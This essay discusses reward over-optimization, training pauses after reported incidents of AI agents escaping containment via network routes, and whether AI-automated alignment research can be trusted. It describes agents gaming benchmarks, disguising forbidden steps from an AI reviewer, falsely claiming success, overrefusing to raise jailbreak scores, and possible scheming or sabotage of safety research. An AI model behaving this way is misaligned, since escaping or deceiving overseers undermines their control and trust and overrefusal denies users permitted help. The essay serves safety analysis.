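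OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It blocked the DNS route at two independent layers, abandoned the run, and planned a new one with more work on alignment. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that the reward for the original run already penalized this kind of escape. The agent escaped anyway, so including the penalty in the proxy wasn't enough to prevent it.

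日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports further changes that OpenAI described in November. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Once someone orders a halt, the system stops the model's output within 35 seconds. That limit would have made little difference in September, when most of the delay came from a failed shutdown and indecision. The automatic stop addresses both problems if the monitors cover every environment.

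Defenders of iteration can point out that the September incident was less serious than July's, and that OpenAI noticed it quickly and stopped work in response to both. Critics can reply that the August fixes lasted about a month, and that the agent got around a blocked connection by finding another one. Both sides are right, and the September incident was more informative than July's because it exposed a weakness in the response to alarms. OpenAI expects it may need more pauses as models become more capable.

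The pauses added only about 25 days in total. In the race model, if researchers had an even chance of finding a lasting solution within five years, they would have just under a 1% chance of finding it in those 25 days. Most of the known changes concern containment and monitoring, which limit the damage when a proxy fails but leave the proxy as exploitable as before. The fresh training run is an exception.

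Other developers can respond too. After three escapes of its own, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended nonessential training, according to 北京商报. An industry-wide pause would buy more time but is harder to arrange. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, and that agreement might be difficult. Altman also backed Amodei's public call to slow development, which, according to TechSpot, has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

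### Spending the delay on harder optimization

Even developers who respond to warnings may lose the benefit of a delay before any warning comes. A better proxy makes further optimization more rewarding, so they may optimize harder and end up as close to divergence as before. No published study seems to measure how often this happens, so the argument below is based on reasoning about how the remedies work.

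The best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues fitted shows what developers would gain. Suppose the true reward peaks at 10 nats with a value of 100, and a remedy halves β, the rate at which over-optimization reduces the reward.

| What developers do | Optimization pressure | True reward | Distance from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the old peak, without the remedy | 10 nats | 100 | 0 nats |
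| Add the remedy but optimize no harder | 10 nats | 150 | 30 nats |
| Optimize somewhat harder | 22.5 nats | 188 | 17.5 nats |
| Go to the new peak | 40 nats | 200 | 0 nats |

Developers who keep the old level of pressure get half of the possible improvement and the whole safety margin, while those who go to the new peak double the true reward but have no margin left. The curve is nearly flat close to its peak, so the last 17.5 nats add less than 7% to the reward. A developer who could see this curve would have a good reason to stop early.

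But developers see the proxy score, which keeps rising past that point. Competition gives them another reason to continue, since a small improvement may decide which model customers choose. Some research already relaxes the safeguards. Coste and colleagues counted it as an advantage that their ensemble could work with a much weaker drift penalty, and DAPO dropped the penalty altogether. These are sensible ways to get a better model, but they give up some of the protection the remedies could have provided.

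If a more robust reward model makes it safe to train today's system for longer, developers may also use it to train a larger, more capable system instead. Beigi and colleagues' smallest model hardly exploited its tests, but the next size up did so about half the time. A remedy tested on one system could therefore leave no safety margin in its successor, even if developers apply no more optimization pressure.

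Developers don't have to use all the extra optimization that a remedy makes possible. OpenAI's decision to keep its largest planned run on hold shows that a company can leave some capability unused, at least after a public failure. A developer could make that restraint less dependent on such a failure by setting a limit on optimization before testing a remedy, then raising the limit only when a measure kept out of training shows that the true reward is still rising.

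## Whether AI-assisted research can deliver in time and be trusted

Most people who defend delay expect AI systems to do much of the missing alignment research before the delay ends. In experiments, AI agents have already found training methods that reduce known alignment failures, often within a day, but people had decided beforehand how to measure success. A company that wants to know whether its next, more capable system is safe has no such measure, so it would have to judge the AI-written research directly.

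### Agents that repair known failures

The best evidence so far comes from an Anthropic experiment reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking, obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection) and giving in to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards (jailbreaks).

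Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and the agent tried again. Agents could reuse each other's code, but they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use any benchmark's test questions. Chen and colleagues threw out methods that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

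A method's score on each of three to five benchmarks was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents maximized the geometric mean of these scores, so they had to improve on every benchmark. For example, a method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of 15%.

One target model correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital, but answered Sydney if a document in the prompt said so. Training it to ignore added text would have fixed this but also taught it to ignore legitimate instructions. The winning method used pairs of examples that differed only in whether the added statement was true, and trained the model to correct the false statement and continue normally from the true one. The agent reasoned that the model could tell the two apart only by whether they were true.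 This method closed 82% of the gap.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, models trained with the top-scoring methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents never saw. Leading methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained models in almost all audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving.

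### One benchmark was not enough

The methods generalized only when agents had to satisfy several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues had one team optimize for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on another, and it widened the gap by 11.9% on a third.

In a repeat of the test, three teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. All three made progress on their own benchmark, but their winning models did about as well on average as the untrained model on the benchmarks they hadn't seen. Refusing more requests was an easy way to raise the score. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Only a separate check on refusals kept such methods out.

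This is the divergence between a proxy and the true goal, except that an AI researcher is doing the optimizing. Several benchmarks together make a better proxy than one, but optimizing harder for them may still bring little real improvement. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by benchmark score and audited a few from different parts of the ranking. Lower audit scores mean greater safety.

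| Position in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Audit results improved up to the middle of the ranking but barely improved above it. The agents may have begun to exploit the benchmarks at that point, or there may be a limit to how safe half an hour of training can make a small model. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

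More time didn't always help either. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a 72-billion-parameter model, as measured by audits. They found their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 attempts beat it.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the researchers could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

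The setup of this comparison favors the agents. The researchers submitted each idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs for hours. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise above the average. For three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

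Chen and colleagues therefore conclude only that agents can supply promising methods at a scale people can't match, and that people can then refine those methods. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, though all the agents had read the same literature.

Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden step to get it past the AI reviewer. None of this cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a winner. But the reviewer ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

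In an early test closer to what defenders of delay have in mind, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. However, the test wasn't independent, because the score came from the same kind of audit that the agent had been optimizing for. The unfinished model had also received some alignment-related training before the agent began.

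The main limit of these experiments is that people already knew how to measure all ten failures. The version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, but fallible people choose and build the benchmarks. If a more capable model fails in a new way, agents have nothing to optimize until someone works out how to measure that failure.

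Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment research may improve more slowly than capabilities research. Some harder failures may appear only in tasks that last for days. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each test takes half an hour, but not when each takes a week.

### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and *TasteVal* compared each model with the best of them.

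Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 GPU-hours to match a result that took an expert 40. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

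None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, so this may reflect the small budget more than a weakness of AI. The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the strongest human runs, experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

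For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method, so the two models they tested had to invent their own measures of progress. The models' efficiency fell by about half, although the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks. Suppose the same drop applies to alignment research but not to capabilities research. If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, AI systems would reach a given efficiency at choosing alignment experiments only about three months after reaching it for capabilities experiments.

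That would be encouraging for someone who wants to use a delay of a year or two. But Jaffe and Sherburn could still use the hidden score to find out which solutions were good. Much alignment research has no such score. TasteVal also gives the models their problems, so it doesn't test whether they can choose a problem worth solving.

### Human approval as a proxy

If there is no score, people have to read a piece of research and decide whether it convinces them. When developers use these decisions to train AIs to do research, human approval becomes a proxy for correctness, and optimization can lead the AIs to produce research that is convincing but wrong.

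Suppose agents write 1,000 papers, of which 200 are wrong, and reviewers notice the error in 180 of those. They accept the other 820, of which 20 (2.4%) are wrong. Developers then train the agents until the reviewers find nothing to reject. If the agents replace all 180 rejected papers with sound ones, 2% of the accepted papers are wrong. If they replace 90 with sound papers and 90 with papers whose errors the reviewers can't see, 11% are wrong. The reviewers can't tell which has happened, because every paper looks right to them in both cases.

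Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, explain how this could lead to disaster even if no AI system tries to sabotage the research. They imagine that each generation of AI systems helps people decide whether the next one is safe. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If people can't find a way to align the next system, they at least know they have failed, but if the assessment is wrong and convincing, they deploy a misaligned system and may then use it to assess its successor.

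The argument depends on how well people can judge answers to different tasks. In crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, experts can agree on whether the answer is right. A task is fuzzy if nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer good. People still judge many fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that people consistently judge wrongly, which they call hard to supervise.

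They think a safety assessment can't avoid such tasks. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so researchers test its honesty, look for warning signs inside the network, or experiment on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about how the powerful system will behave.

Human researchers also make such judgments badly. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after new experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Scientists usually correct such mistakes because later results expose them. But with a powerful misaligned system, researchers might discover their mistake only when the system causes a catastrophe.

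Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to catch than human ones. Training on approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI systems may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can write more papers than people have time to read carefully, and solutions for superintelligent systems may use arguments that no person can follow.

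There is some evidence that AI systems misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These cases were easy to recognize because the testers knew that no honest solution existed. They don't show how often a safety assessment would contain an error that nobody notices, and Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate this.

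### How correct papers can support a false conclusion

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is correct. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming as if it is. If the results are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

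But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that even after reading them there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong and the results are uninformative. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, or some 50 times as high. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

AI researchers are likely to share more assumptions than human researchers do, because many of them are copies of the same model. In a small example from the Anthropic experiment, 98% of the agents' methods for working on sycophancy used the same basic approach. In another test, Chen and colleagues started five agents from five different human ideas, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

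This may not matter when a hidden benchmark can show whether a method works. A safety assessment has no such check, so readers have to work out which findings could fail together. They can allow for an assumption they know about, such as the use of the same interpretability tool in several papers, but an assumption none of them has noticed is more dangerous.

The usual proposal for judging difficult AI work is scalable oversight, in which people evaluate the work with help from AI systems. For example, people might break a hard question into easier ones, or listen to two AI systems debate it. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but experts may still disagree on some of the smaller questions. Existing methods also lack a way to combine many uncertain findings that depend on one another.

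When an AI reviewer reports a flaw, people can usually check whether the flaw is real, but a report that nothing is missing gives them no specific claim to check.

### Whether people could recognize a solution

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares are more pessimistic. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people couldn't tell a correct solution to alignment from a wrong one. They expect a real solution to require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and say scientists have made little progress toward it in seventy years. They argue that an AI that could provide that understanding could also deceive people, so people would have to tell honest solutions from traps.

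Rejecting bad plans doesn't solve this problem. If developers send back every plan they find a flaw in, they will eventually receive one where they can't find any. The plan may be sound, or it may just have become too complicated for them. In effect, the developers are optimizing for plans that pass their review.

Yudkowsky and Soares use bank passwords to show that an organization can miss good advice even when it is public. The person who wrote the American guidelines recommending passwords full of numbers and symbols apologized in 2017, when the guidelines changed, but many banks still required such passwords in 2025. Bank executives may not know whether to believe an outside critic or an expensive consultant. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment researchers are in a similar position, since they have had years to compare plans and still haven't shown they can identify the good ones.

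This argument is strongest if alignment depends on a single theory that people can't test in parts. People can test many smaller contributions without fully understanding them. For example, a hidden benchmark can show that a training method makes today's models more honest, even if nobody knows why it works. But such tests are a weaker answer to Yudkowsky and Soares once a model can tell lies that the benchmark's builders can't recognize.

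### Why capabilities research may speed up first

Difficulty judging research would matter less if it slowed capabilities research just as much. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026) argues that it probably won't. The post rates five areas of safety research and five areas of capabilities research on seven factors, such as how clear the feedback is and how much computing power the work needs. A higher score means AI should be able to speed up the area more easily. Capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21, with alignment theory lowest at 4.04.

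These are rough judgments by the author and several AI models, and the author asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. The ratings are more useful for seeing where the gap comes from. Safety research averages 3.4 for the quality of its feedback, compared with 7.5 for capabilities research. But it needs less computing power, and that advantage is almost as large as its disadvantage in feedback. If its feedback were as good as capabilities research's, the overall gap would shrink from 1.24 points to about 0.06.

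The post therefore recommends turning more safety problems into problems with measurable results. This would help AI researchers get started, but the measures have to be good. The agents that optimized for a single jailbreak benchmark had clear feedback but still produced methods that hardly worked elsewhere.

### Starting with research that people can test

Carlsmith agrees that people may struggle to evaluate AI-written alignment research, but he thinks they can work up to the hardest parts. Research is easiest to evaluate when its goal is to improve a number. The questions in ordinary science are vaguer, such as whether an experiment supports a theory, but scientists have a fairly good record of answering them because they can test predictions or check the mathematics. Carlsmith is most worried about what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue. Philosophers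 and people who try to predict the distant future often work this way, and many of their disagreements never end.

Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, in that researchers can run experiments to study what happens inside a network or how a model's behavior changes in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith would start with this experimental work and then have AIs improve the methods people use to judge the rest of alignment research, for example by testing forms of scalable oversight that nobody has thought of yet.

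Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that fit this plan. An agent could hide errors in a collection of research papers, and people with AI assistance could try to find them. Researchers could also give non-experts questions that experts can answer reliably, and measure which kinds of AI assistance bring the two groups' answers closer together. The results would show how well an evaluation method works when someone knows the truth, but would be weaker evidence about questions that no expert can answer.

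People can also judge research partly by how it was produced. A reader who can't check a textbook on string theory may trust it because its authors are careful physicists. Similarly, people might trust an AI system on difficult questions if they understood how it generalizes from easier ones. They could study this by training it on easy problems and testing it on harder ones with known answers. But the system may have learned to give answers that look right to people. It would then pass every test they can grade and still give wrong answers to the questions they can't check.

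Carlsmith's first automated researchers only have to match the best human experts, so their work would be of a quality that people already judge. However, people usually know that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, and they may not know this about an AI system.

Companies have commercial reasons to improve evaluation anyway. But Carlsmith notes that solutions from other sciences may come too late, and that mistakes in those sciences may be less dangerous.

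If the AIs doing the research are scheming, people need much stronger checks. A scheming system might sabotage its work or hold back good ideas. Carlsmith finds it frightening to rely on such systems at all. If people had to, he would be more hopeful about work they can test directly, and would use that work mainly to learn how to rule out scheming in later systems.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that people should improve their evaluation methods. They still differ on how much untestable judgment people will need before they can trust the first automated alignment researchers. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experiments can provide most of what people need, although he accepts that someone still has to combine the evidence into an argument for safety. Bowkis and colleagues think this step could go badly wrong even if the experiments are sound.

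The amount of evidence probably matters a lot, because a few people can examine the assumptions behind ten important experiments but not those behind 10,000 AI-written papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new, informative results that people can check. Other agents would then try to predict the original findings from these results, which would show how much information was lost.

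### Time to judge the research

Developers can prepare some of these checks before they have AI systems that match the best researchers. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, criticizes the plan to build such a system and then ask it to solve alignment, because people may suddenly have to choose among thousands of proposals with little time to understand each one. He recommends preparing well-defined projects and measures that are hard to game, so that each new system can immediately help make the next one safer.

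Carlsmith also warns that researchers could run out of time even if they can evaluate the work and prevent scheming. A delay has to last long enough for researchers to both do the research and evaluate it, and AI may speed up these two tasks by very different amounts.

In one example from the race model, AI systems had two years before their proxy failed, and they did ten years of research in one year. Suppose instead that eight of the ten years are for doing the research and two are for judging it. If AI speeds up only doing the research, by the same factor of ten, the total is 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 years, and the proxy fails before the work is finished. If better methods also let people judge the research twice as fast, the total is 1.8 years, just within the two-year limit.

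Developers under pressure could also save time by judging proposed solutions less carefully. If they accept a wrong one after a year, they may remove their limits on optimization and train a more capable system, even though the old proxy would have held for another year. To avoid this, they would have to reserve part of the delay for other people to attack the solution, as cryptographers do with a new cipher.
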